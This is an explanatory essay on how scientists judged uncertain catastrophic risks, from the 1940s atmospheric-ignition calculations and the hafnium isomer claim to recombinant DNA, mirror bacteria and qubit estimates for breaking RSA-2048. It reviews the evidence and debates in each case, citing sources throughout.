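In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. They discussed using the heat of a fission bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world.

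Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled in a 1991 interview that the question "caused great excitement" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Bethe meanwhile worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced.

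But nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe was relying entirely on theory. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that wartime secrecy also prevented outside review of the check, and that the people doing it wanted the bomb to work.

The answer depended on whether the air would gain energy faster than it lost it, much as a chain reaction in uranium depends on the neutrons gained and lost. Fusing nuclei would heat the air, but electrons in the hot air would turn some of that energy into X-rays, which would escape because air is transparent to them. The threshold quantity was therefore the ratio of energy loss to gain, and a reaction could spread only if that ratio was below 1. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) used the same comparison to explain why the Sun burns and the sea would not. Radiation takes a very long time to escape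 the Sun, but it would leave a small volume of hot water almost at once.

Emil Konopinski did much of the detailed work at Los Alamos during the war, according to Teller's account in Time's *The Work of Many Men*. The surviving analysis is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei were as likely to react as their physical size allowed, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the most they thought usable. Even with these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered.

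The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment printed in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that at the most dangerous temperature the energy loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. He adds that this temperature was tens of billions of degrees. Bethe estimated that a bomb of the time would heat the surrounding air to about one million degrees.

In the report's abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that even with far larger bombs, a further loss of energy to radiation would make a chain reaction in air impossible. Wiescher and Langanke, however, take the abstract to mean that such bombs might still be dangerous. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded at the end of the report. They allowed for a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and they asked for more work because the argument was complex and had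 little experimental support.

### Why a best estimate was not enough

In 1941 the National Academy of Sciences committee could tolerate a fifty-fold uncertainty in the critical mass because a bomb was practical anywhere in that range. To rule out a burning atmosphere, physicists likewise had to show that the atmosphere would not ignite anywhere in the range of possible values, including values they thought very unlikely, so a best estimate was not enough.

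Suppose a physicist's best estimate is that air loses energy 100 times as fast as it gains it, but the reaction rate might be 1,000 times higher than assumed. The true ratio of loss to gain could then be 0.1, and the air would burn. If the physicist instead assumes the highest physically possible reaction rate and still gets a ratio of 1.6, the air would not burn at any possible rate. The second result is much more reassuring despite the smaller number, because it is a lower bound on the ratio.

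Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could allow for uncertainty in the reaction rate by exaggerating it, but their bound did not cover any process they had overlooked, so later checks were worthwhile. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles. According to Wellerstein, Breit's group improved some of the methods and reached essentially the same conclusion.

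At about the same time, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and measured how often they reacted. According to Y-12, the plant where they worked, they found the rate too low for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability was below the one Teller's group had assumed, so the 1946 assumption was indeed pessimistic. They also write that security rules kept anyone from telling the experimenters directly why the data mattered. If so, Zucker and Reynolds had less reason to hope for a particular answer, but according to the plant's own history, Zucker worked on the ignition question from the start.

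Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the exercise in 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear. They inflated the nitrogen reaction to five times the size-based limit at high energies, set other reaction rates at ten to a thousand times their measured values, and simulated a 375-megaton explosion (Batzel, 1975, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*). The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel, the laboratory's director, called ignition "completely impossible".

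Stars supplied a different kind of evidence. They contain the elements common in air and water, at temperatures far above those a 1946 bomb would produce in its surroundings, yet they burn over millions or billions of years rather than exploding. Bethe treated this only as support for the calculations, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

### Compton's three in a million

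The best-known figure for the risk of destroying the earth appeared in 1959, fourteen years after the first test, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage. Others have misreported it, including Horgan, who gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

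Bethe rejected Buck's number, writing in 1976 that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". He also said that Compton had never seen the calculations, which would explain why Compton still worried. AI Impacts was looking for precedents because AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate such odds. It thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he lived until 1962 and never disputed the article, though this is weak evidence.

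It is hard to see what calculation could have produced three in a million. Dividing the energy lost by the energy gained gives a ratio, and the air does not burn if that ratio is safely above 1. A probability would have to describe something else, such as the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. If the figure meant that, Bethe and Compton could both have had a point, because ignition was impossible if the calculation was right, but someone who had not checked it could reasonably put the chance of an error above zero.

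Bethe's language also became firmer. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In his 1946 article he described the margins as enormous but wanted physicists to check them in detail before testing any improved bomb. By 1976 Breit's review, the Oak Ridge measurements and hundreds of nuclear tests had given him good reason to be more certain, but he was also describing what physicists had known in 1945.

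If Compton did accept odds of three in a million, he accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, based on the 1945 population of about 2.3 billion and not counting future generations. The physicist Adrian Kent later argued, about a particle collider, that people with no stake in an experiment should help set acceptable risk limits well before it takes place. The atomic bomb project's own scientists and officials made that judgment in secret for the first bomb.

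### The hydrogen bomb: a wrong route to a real weapon

Teller had thought of the possibility that the atmosphere could ignite while working on a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would start fusion in deuterium. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite. They later found that it was very difficult. The group had therefore at first overestimated how easily a fission bomb could start fusion, both in the nitrogen they worried about and in the deuterium they hoped to use.

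The question became urgent after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, considered whether to develop a bomb it called the "Super". Its members wrote in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they expected the bomb to obliterate a hundred square miles or more. They consulted the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer.

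In October the committee's members advised against an all-out effort, largely because they thought the weapon too destructive. But they believed an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. They also warned that more theoretical work could not settle whether the weapon would work, and that many tests might be needed before anyone had a workable model or could be sure there was none.

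President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. Bethe said there was no clear technical programme to follow at that time, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. During 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett at Los Alamos calculated by hand how the original scheme would behave. Their results were discouraging, as were those of later computer calculations. Bethe testified that the new work showed that the optimism of autumn 1949 had been "very shaky".

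Ulam and Everett's discouraging calculations applied only to the scheme they had tested. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, and many of the doubters soon accepted that it would probably work. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the 1949 programme had been a "tortured thing", but that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device based on the new approach at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific, with a yield of about ten megatons.

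That was three years after the committee had given the weapon a better than even chance of success within five years. A single success cannot show that the odds were right, but the members had been careful to give a probability only for the whole effort and had declined to give one for any particular model. Their forecast could therefore still hold if the leading scheme failed. They were less accurate about theory, which did much to discredit one route in 1950 and persuaded sceptics to back another in 1951.

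People later argued over whether reluctant scientists had delayed the weapon. Bethe (1982) published an essay he had written in 1954 to answer a book by the journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair, which in his view gave Los Alamos no credit for the technical work. He told the hearing that there had been no delay. Bethe had publicly opposed developing the weapon, so he was not a neutral witness, but the failure of the original scheme supports his account. More people and money in 1949 might have exposed the scheme's problems sooner but would not have made it work.

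Physicists could be badly wrong about the size of the capability even after its existence was beyond doubt. The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six, according to a modern caption to Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Ord argues that because weapon scientists made so serious a mistake in a calculation they had worked on for longer, their verdict on atmospheric ignition deserved less trust. He attributes the error to a wrong assumption about one isotope of lithium in the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this common explanation false.

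The surprise at Bravo shows that experts overlook things. But the forecast yield was a best estimate, and it is not very strange for one to be off by a factor of two and a half. The ignition analysis calculated a bound, using a reaction rate set pessimistically high, so an error of the same size in the true rate would not have changed its conclusion. Ord's argument is stronger against the checks of 1942 to 1945, when nobody outside the project could ask what its physicists had left out.

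### The hafnium claim

A nuclear isomer is a nucleus in an excited state that can last a long time before it releases its extra energy as gamma rays. One isomer of hafnium-178 has a half-life of 31 years and stores about 2.4 million electron volts per nucleus. Gram for gram, that is roughly 300,000 times the energy of TNT, though far less than fission releases. The energy normally comes out over decades, so the isomer could be a weapon only if someone found a way to release the energy on demand.

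In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues reported in *Physical Review Letters* that they had made the isomer decay faster. In 1998 they had exposed a small sample to X-rays from a dental machine, and some of the gamma rays the sample emitted became about 4 per cent more intense.

Physicists had strong theoretical reasons for doubt. The isomer decays extremely slowly because its nucleus is in a state very different from the lower ones. An X-ray could speed up the decay only by raising the nucleus to a nearby state that decays faster. Physicists knew a good deal about how readily nuclei absorb such X-rays, and the reported effect was many orders of magnitude larger than they expected. Collins's group later suggested that the atom's electrons absorbed the X-ray and passed its energy to the nucleus. That process exists, but it is very rare in the other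 elements where physicists have measured it.

There was also an energy problem like the one Rutherford had raised about splitting atoms with protons. An X-ray of 10,000 electron volts that triggered a release of 2.4 million would yield about 240 times its own energy. But the whole process would gain energy only if at least one X-ray in 240 triggered a release, and the atom's electrons absorb nearly all of them. Even a real 4 per cent effect would have been far from enough to make an explosive.

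JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, examined isomers as possible explosives and was unconvinced. The reviewers could not rule out the effect Collins reported, because an unknown process might produce it. But a more intense X-ray source could test the claim directly. If X-rays caused the extra decays, more X-rays should cause proportionally more. A source 1,000 times as intense would turn a 4 per cent increase into a 4,000 per cent increase, which would be too large to mistake for noise.

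Physicists from the Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories ran such an experiment with Argonne's powerful X-ray source. In 2001 they reported finding no effect and set an upper limit orders of magnitude below Collins's value. Supporters of the claim answered that the team had used the wrong X-ray energies, so the team searched at lower energies and again found nothing. Collins's group continued to report positive results, but no independent group reproduced them.

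The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, nevertheless spent several million dollars on the subject. In 2003 it had a panel studying how to produce the isomer in quantity, although only Collins and his collaborators had seen the effect that would make it useful. Congress cut off the money in 2004, after press coverage and criticism from physicists.

DARPA exists to fund ideas that will probably fail, and a small chance of a new kind of explosive could have justified a cheap first replication, even though the theory was so unfavourable. After a far more sensitive experiment found nothing, the chance was much smaller, and supporters needed to say in advance which result would change their minds. Without that commitment, they could answer each failure by claiming that the effect occurred at a different X-ray energy. The replications should have settled the question for funders by 2001, or at the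 latest after the search at lower energies.

### Theory, measurement, replication and incentives

Physicists could trust theory most when they used it to set limits on well-understood processes. Bethe noted that nuclei in bomb-heated air would have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories, so he was not extrapolating beyond what they had studied. The theory that counted against the hafnium claim also concerned familiar processes. The original hydrogen bomb scheme was harder to judge because its success depended on many processes interacting at once, and an error in calculating any of them could change the predicted outcome.

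Measurements were scarce in all three cases and served different purposes. The Oak Ridge experimenters measured a quantity that others had already bounded, so their result could only widen the margin or expose a mistake in the assumptions. For the hydrogen bomb, measured reaction rates helped physicists compare schemes, but only a full-scale test could show that a whole device worked. The entire hafnium claim depended on Collins's measurement of a small change in a signal that was already present.

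Replication was most informative when people changed something that could have produced a different answer. Breit reworked the theory of ignition, Zucker and Reynolds measured the assumed rate, and the Livermore team included reactions that earlier work had not emphasised. They all worked for or with the weapons programme, so they could still have shared a blind spot. The Argonne experiment was a better test, because a real effect would have shown up more strongly there than in Dallas.

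The scientists in the three cases had different incentives. Those who wanted the atomic bomb had a reason to conclude that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller partly offset this bias by using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. At Los Alamos in 1950, Ulam and Everett undermined a scheme their own laboratory had been ordered to pursue, which makes their result more credible. The hafnium researchers needed a positive result to keep their funding, and officials who feared missing a revolutionary weapon had a reason to keep paying.

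## 1974 to 2026: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice warned about organisms that nobody had made yet. In 1974 they worried about bacteria carrying genes from other species, and in 2024 about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. After the first warning, they made and tested the organisms under precautions and became much less worried. They cannot do the same with mirror bacteria, because making even one would itself be dangerous.

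### The Berg letter and the pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that biologists have joined together from different sources. By 1974 they had put DNA from frogs and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. Several groups planned to do the same with DNA from viruses and other animals. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist.

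In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique.

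The signatories were alarmed mainly because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely. But the bacteria would harm people only if they escaped and then survived or passed on their DNA, and if that DNA did damage in its new surroundings. The signatories did not estimate how likely this was. They wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked for experiments to measure the hazards.

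Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Berg's group asked for more than the physicists, who had wanted to withhold results while continuing their experiments.

In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, on the California coast, with lawyers present. The library gives their number as 150 and Time as 134. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated hazard, and that some experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines, which set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some work and prohibited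 the experiments that seemed most dangerous. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the lawyer Alta Charo recalled that some states and towns had their own rules or bans before the federal government acted.

### What the risk tests could show

Most of this research used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that *E. coli* was understood better than any other species, even humans. This knowledge helped people judge the risk. In 1975 British researchers reported that K-12 usually disappeared within days from the guts of volunteers who had swallowed it. Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

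Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then ran the best-known test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small hazard would probably show. Mice that received K-12 bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. In 1979 the researchers reported that some other forms of the recombinant DNA could infect mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and again in the early 1980s.

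These experiments tested only a few of the organisms people had worried about. A harmless result with K-12 and polyoma was little evidence about other bacteria or genes for toxins. Tests on small numbers of animals also cannot rule out rare events. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Biologists became more confident partly because they understood why K-12 did so badly outside the laboratory, and later because thousands of laboratories used recombinant DNA without causing an epidemic.

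James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided it was a mistake. Berg defended it decades later, arguing that scientists had won the public's trust by warning about their own work. Berg has the better case, because in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured people, and a pause of several months did little damage compared with the harm it might have prevented. Watson's complaint is stronger against the detailed rules that followed, which took years to relax.

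The pause also had a stated purpose and a way to end. Charo contrasted this kind of pause with the advice of a 2015 summit on human genome editing, whose organisers wanted to wait for a "societal consensus" but did not define it. She said a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a disguised ban.

### Bacteria in the mirror

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but biologists might one day make it in a laboratory. With suitable nutrients and no other organisms around, it should live much like an ordinary bacterium.

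Other organisms might have trouble fighting mirror bacteria. An immune receptor recognises a microbe's molecules by their shape, which The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* compares to a lock accepting a key, and mirror-image molecules may not fit. Immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies, but mirror proteins resist cutting. Viruses that attack bacteria also depend on molecules fitting together. Some defences do not depend on handedness, including the reactive oxygen chemicals that immune cells release. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, expected such defences to remain effective, though perhaps to act more slowly.

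The basic worry is old. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* whose writers expected mirror life to have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life and advised anyone making it to consider this first. Few people seem to have taken much notice. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, enthusiasm faded only when synthetic biologists discussed the goal with scientists in other fields. Other scientists knew more about immunity and ecology than those who knew how to build cells.

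In December 2024, 38 scientists from these fields published a joint warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and wanted nobody to try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not trust laboratory containment, which could fail by accident, or deliberately weakened strains, which might not stay weak. They did not object to most research on mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines.

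Most of the signatories had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The warning is more credible because the signatories were asking funders to reject work that some of them had wanted to do, but this is not evidence about how a mirror bacterium would behave.

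### Is it too early to act?

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins and DNA at Westlake University in China, published the fullest objection, in *Nature* (2025). He stressed that mirror organisms are a long way off. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components, many still uncharacterised. Researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts. Zhu suggested using the first such cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to restrict mirror organisms. In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John Evans and four colleagues also preferred decision points to a ban. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the *Science* warning.

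In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) rejected waiting for signs of progress. They saw few reliable early warnings and feared that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Zhu's checkpoint would at least be visible, but nobody knows whether it would come early enough, because nobody knows how long researchers would then need to make a mirror cell. Two of the 38 authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, though AI could shorten that by speeding up biology.

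Zhu and Adamala's group agree on more than the argument over a ban suggests. Zhu agreed that nobody should create dangerous organisms of either handedness, and Adamala's group did not want to stop most of the kinds of research he does. They mainly disagree about whether to start restricting some steps towards a mirror cell now. Broad restrictions could harm Zhu's work, but that doesn't make his account of the technical obstacles wrong.

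### Would a mirror bacterium spread?

Scientists also disagree about what would happen outside the laboratory. Many nutrients are chiral, so a mirror bacterium could not use them as easily as its ordinary competitors do. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint based on mathematical models, concluded that a shortage of usable food and competition from established microbes might severely limit a mirror bacterium's growth in many conditions.

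That July, six scientists, several of whom had signed the 2024 warning, replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the models but disputed the conclusion. Several of the models assumed that mirror and ordinary bacteria would die at the same rate. In lakes, soils and animal bodies, viruses, predators and immune cells kill many bacteria, and a mirror bacterium might escape much of this. When the models included a predator that attacked only the ordinary bacteria, the mirror bacteria could invade.

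An invented example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a lake reproduce and die at the same rate, and that predators and viruses cause 80 per cent of the deaths. A mirror strain escapes all the predators and viruses, but it is short of food and reproduces at 0.4 times the normal rate. It dies at 0.2 times the normal rate, so its numbers grow. If predators and viruses instead cause 30 per cent of deaths among ordinary bacteria, the mirror strain dies at 0.7 times the normal rate and disappears.

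The reply is persuasive about the models, because a model that leaves out the supposed advantage of mirror bacteria cannot test whether that advantage is large enough. But the reply does not establish how much of the attack a real mirror bacterium would escape. According to the reply, this would probably depend on the environment and the strain.

### One threshold or many

The ratio of births to deaths is a threshold quantity, like the multiplication factor k that Fermi estimated from his test piles. But nobody has a mirror bacterium in which to measure the ratio, which would be different in every lake, soil and host and could change as the bacterium evolved.

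The larger judgment also combines several steps. A global disaster would happen only if someone made a mirror bacterium, it escaped, it grew in the wild, it infected many species, and countermeasures failed. A biologist who gives each of these five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of disaster at about 33 per cent. One who gives each step a 50 per cent chance would put it at about 3 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the overall risk.

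Some of the steps depend on the same assumption, that living things will fail to recognise mirror molecules. According to slides from the National Academies workshop, most of the proposed hazards depend on two suppositions, that mirror bacteria would have few predators in the wild and that immune systems would recognise them poorly. If handedness matters less than the scientists who issued the warning think, both suppositions become less likely at once. Evidence about recognition is therefore especially valuable, and researchers can collect some of it safely.

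### Evidence without the organism

Immunologists can expose cells or animals to isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (Stamper, 2026), a review presented at an immunology conference, found that mirror proteins generally provoked weak antibody and T-cell responses or none. Much of the evidence is old, and some samples may have contained ordinary amino acids. But that contamination would probably have made the responses look stronger than they were, so it gives little reason to expect a stronger response to pure mirror proteins.

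A whole bacterium could still behave differently. Zhu pointed out that its surface would include sugar chains, which vary more in handedness in nature than proteins do and might provoke a stronger reaction. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids (small laboratory-grown tissues).

People with immune deficiencies provide indirect evidence. Even partial loss of the ability to recognise microbes can make normally harmless bacteria deadly, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. This supports the claim that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous if the immune system recognised it poorly, but doesn't show how poorly the immune system would recognise one. Ecologists can also measure how many ordinary bacteria die from viruses and predators in different places, which would show where escaping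 them would help mirror bacteria most.

Fermi could calculate from a small pile how a larger one would behave, but biologists have no comparable way to predict from the response to one protein how a living cell would fare in a forest. To be reassured, they would also need good results across many species and environments, because a single vulnerable food crop could be enough for a disaster.

### The position in 2026

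Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, according to Ireland's (2026) *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, but official bodies had mostly sided with precaution by then. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March, called for international guardrails well before anyone could create such an organism. The Carnegie Endowment, whose working group is preparing policy recommendations, quotes the board's conclusion that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example. Several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

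Official concern has grown faster than the independent evidence. The National Academies published the proceedings of a two-day workshop, not a consensus assessment. Participants held varied views of the threat, and one point they raised was the lack of significant evidence for assessing it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by eleven of the *Science* paper's authors, had requested the workshop and also sponsored the conference session at which Stamper spoke. The RAND researchers started from the experts' assessment of the danger, so their report adds a strategy but no new test of the biology.

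Adamala and colleagues invited evidence that would prove them wrong, but did not specify what would count as compelling. Workshop participants asked for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts, and for clear technical milestones at which work would pause for a review of the evidence.

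## 1994 to 2026: quantum computers that could break encryption

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released three standards for cryptography that should withstand attack by a quantum computer, according to NIST's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. No quantum computer can yet break the older methods, but governments and companies have set dates to stop using them. They are relying on a mathematical proof from 1994 and on growing evidence that engineers can build the machine it describes.

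### What Shor proved

Each user of RSA, a widely used encryption system, publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who worked out the primes could read that user's messages or forge their signature. In RSA-2048 the published number is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. The best known attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need more than 160 million years. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do it faster, but decades of attempts have not produced a method that threatens keys of this size.

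In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could find a number's prime factors efficiently. His algorithm looks for the period of a repeating sequence. For example, successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the pattern repeats, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

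For a number of 617 digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a group of them can be in a combination of a vast number of values. Shor showed how to make these values interfere, like overlapping waves, so that a measurement reveals information about the period. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length requires only about eight times as much work.

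The mathematics is now about as certain as it can be. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof for RSA-2048. But its resource counts leave out noise, the small disturbances that cause errors in every real quantum machine. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error, and one of 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. So Shor had shown that the attack was possible in principle, but not that anyone could build a machine to carry it out.

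### The error threshold

Ordinary computers can protect data by keeping copies, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually disturbs it. In 1995 Shor showed how to protect a qubit without copying it, by spreading its information across nine qubits so that a machine could detect and correct an error without reading the data. The protected unit is now called a logical qubit, and the hardware qubits that make it up are called physical qubits.

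This did not settle the matter, because the extra qubits and checks also introduce errors. Between 1996 and 1998, several groups proved that error correction can still work if the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold and errors in different places are not too closely related. Under those conditions, a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable, whereas above the threshold it makes the qubit less reliable. The threshold plays much the same role as a multiplication factor of 1 in a chain reaction.

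If each enlargement of the code halves the logical error rate, ten enlargements reduce it about 1,000-fold and forty reduce it about a trillion-fold. If each enlargement instead raises the error rate, even by a few per cent, extra hardware will not help.

The surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid, has a threshold of roughly 1 per cent in simulations. Experimenters can test whether their machine is below the threshold by enlarging the code and checking whether the logical error rate falls. In 2024 Google researchers did this on Willow, a chip with 105 physical qubits. They protected one logical qubit with grids of three by three, five by five and seven by seven data qubits, and its error rate roughly halved each time they enlarged the grid.

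The Willow test resembles Fermi's experiments with small graphite piles in that Willow's researchers measured the quantity that determines whether a much larger machine can work. It was similarly limited, because they stored one logical qubit rather than computing with many and had to assume that the improvement would continue as the code grew.

### The case that noise will prevent it

Some researchers doubt that assumption. The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that engineers will not be able to reduce noise enough for large-scale error correction, and that errors in interacting qubits will be correlated in ways that make the correction fail. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has objected that a useful machine would have an astronomical number of continuously varying quantities, which nobody could control precisely enough.

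Supporters reply to Dyakonov that the checks in error correction turn small continuous disturbances into a limited set of errors that the machine can identify and reverse, so nobody has to control all those quantities. They reply to Kalai that mathematicians have extended the threshold proofs to some kinds of correlated errors, and that the Willow experiment showed error correction working on a real chip.

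The experiment counts heavily against the view that hardware can never get below the threshold, but it does not rule out problems in larger machines. When the same Google team tested a simpler code with a much lower error rate, bursts of related errors, occurring about once an hour, limited its performance. A calculation to break RSA-2048 might run for 12 hours at a time, so it could encounter about a dozen bursts. An earlier Google chip had reached a similar limit at an error rate thousands of times higher, which suggests engineers can make the bursts rarer. Kalai could still be right if engineers eventually encounter a source of errors they cannot reduce.

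### From 20 million qubits to one million

If error correction works as expected, researchers can estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. The estimate assumes a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbours and one operation in 1,000 fails.

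Six years later, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) kept the same hardware assumptions but cut the number of qubits required by a factor of 20. The saving came from more efficient arithmetic and error correction, and from denser storage of idle qubits. The calculation would take almost five days, which Gidney rounded up to a week.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of physical qubits tenfold again without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed one of them by allowing connections between more distant qubits. This made it possible to pack many logical qubits into one code and brought the estimate below 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) lowered the estimate further by using cat qubits, which are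 designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The most recent estimate, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), returns to Gidney's hardware model and reduces the running time rather than the number of qubits.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, nearest neighbours only |
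| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer-range connections |
| Londe, October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits with almost no bit-flip errors |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Same as 2019 |

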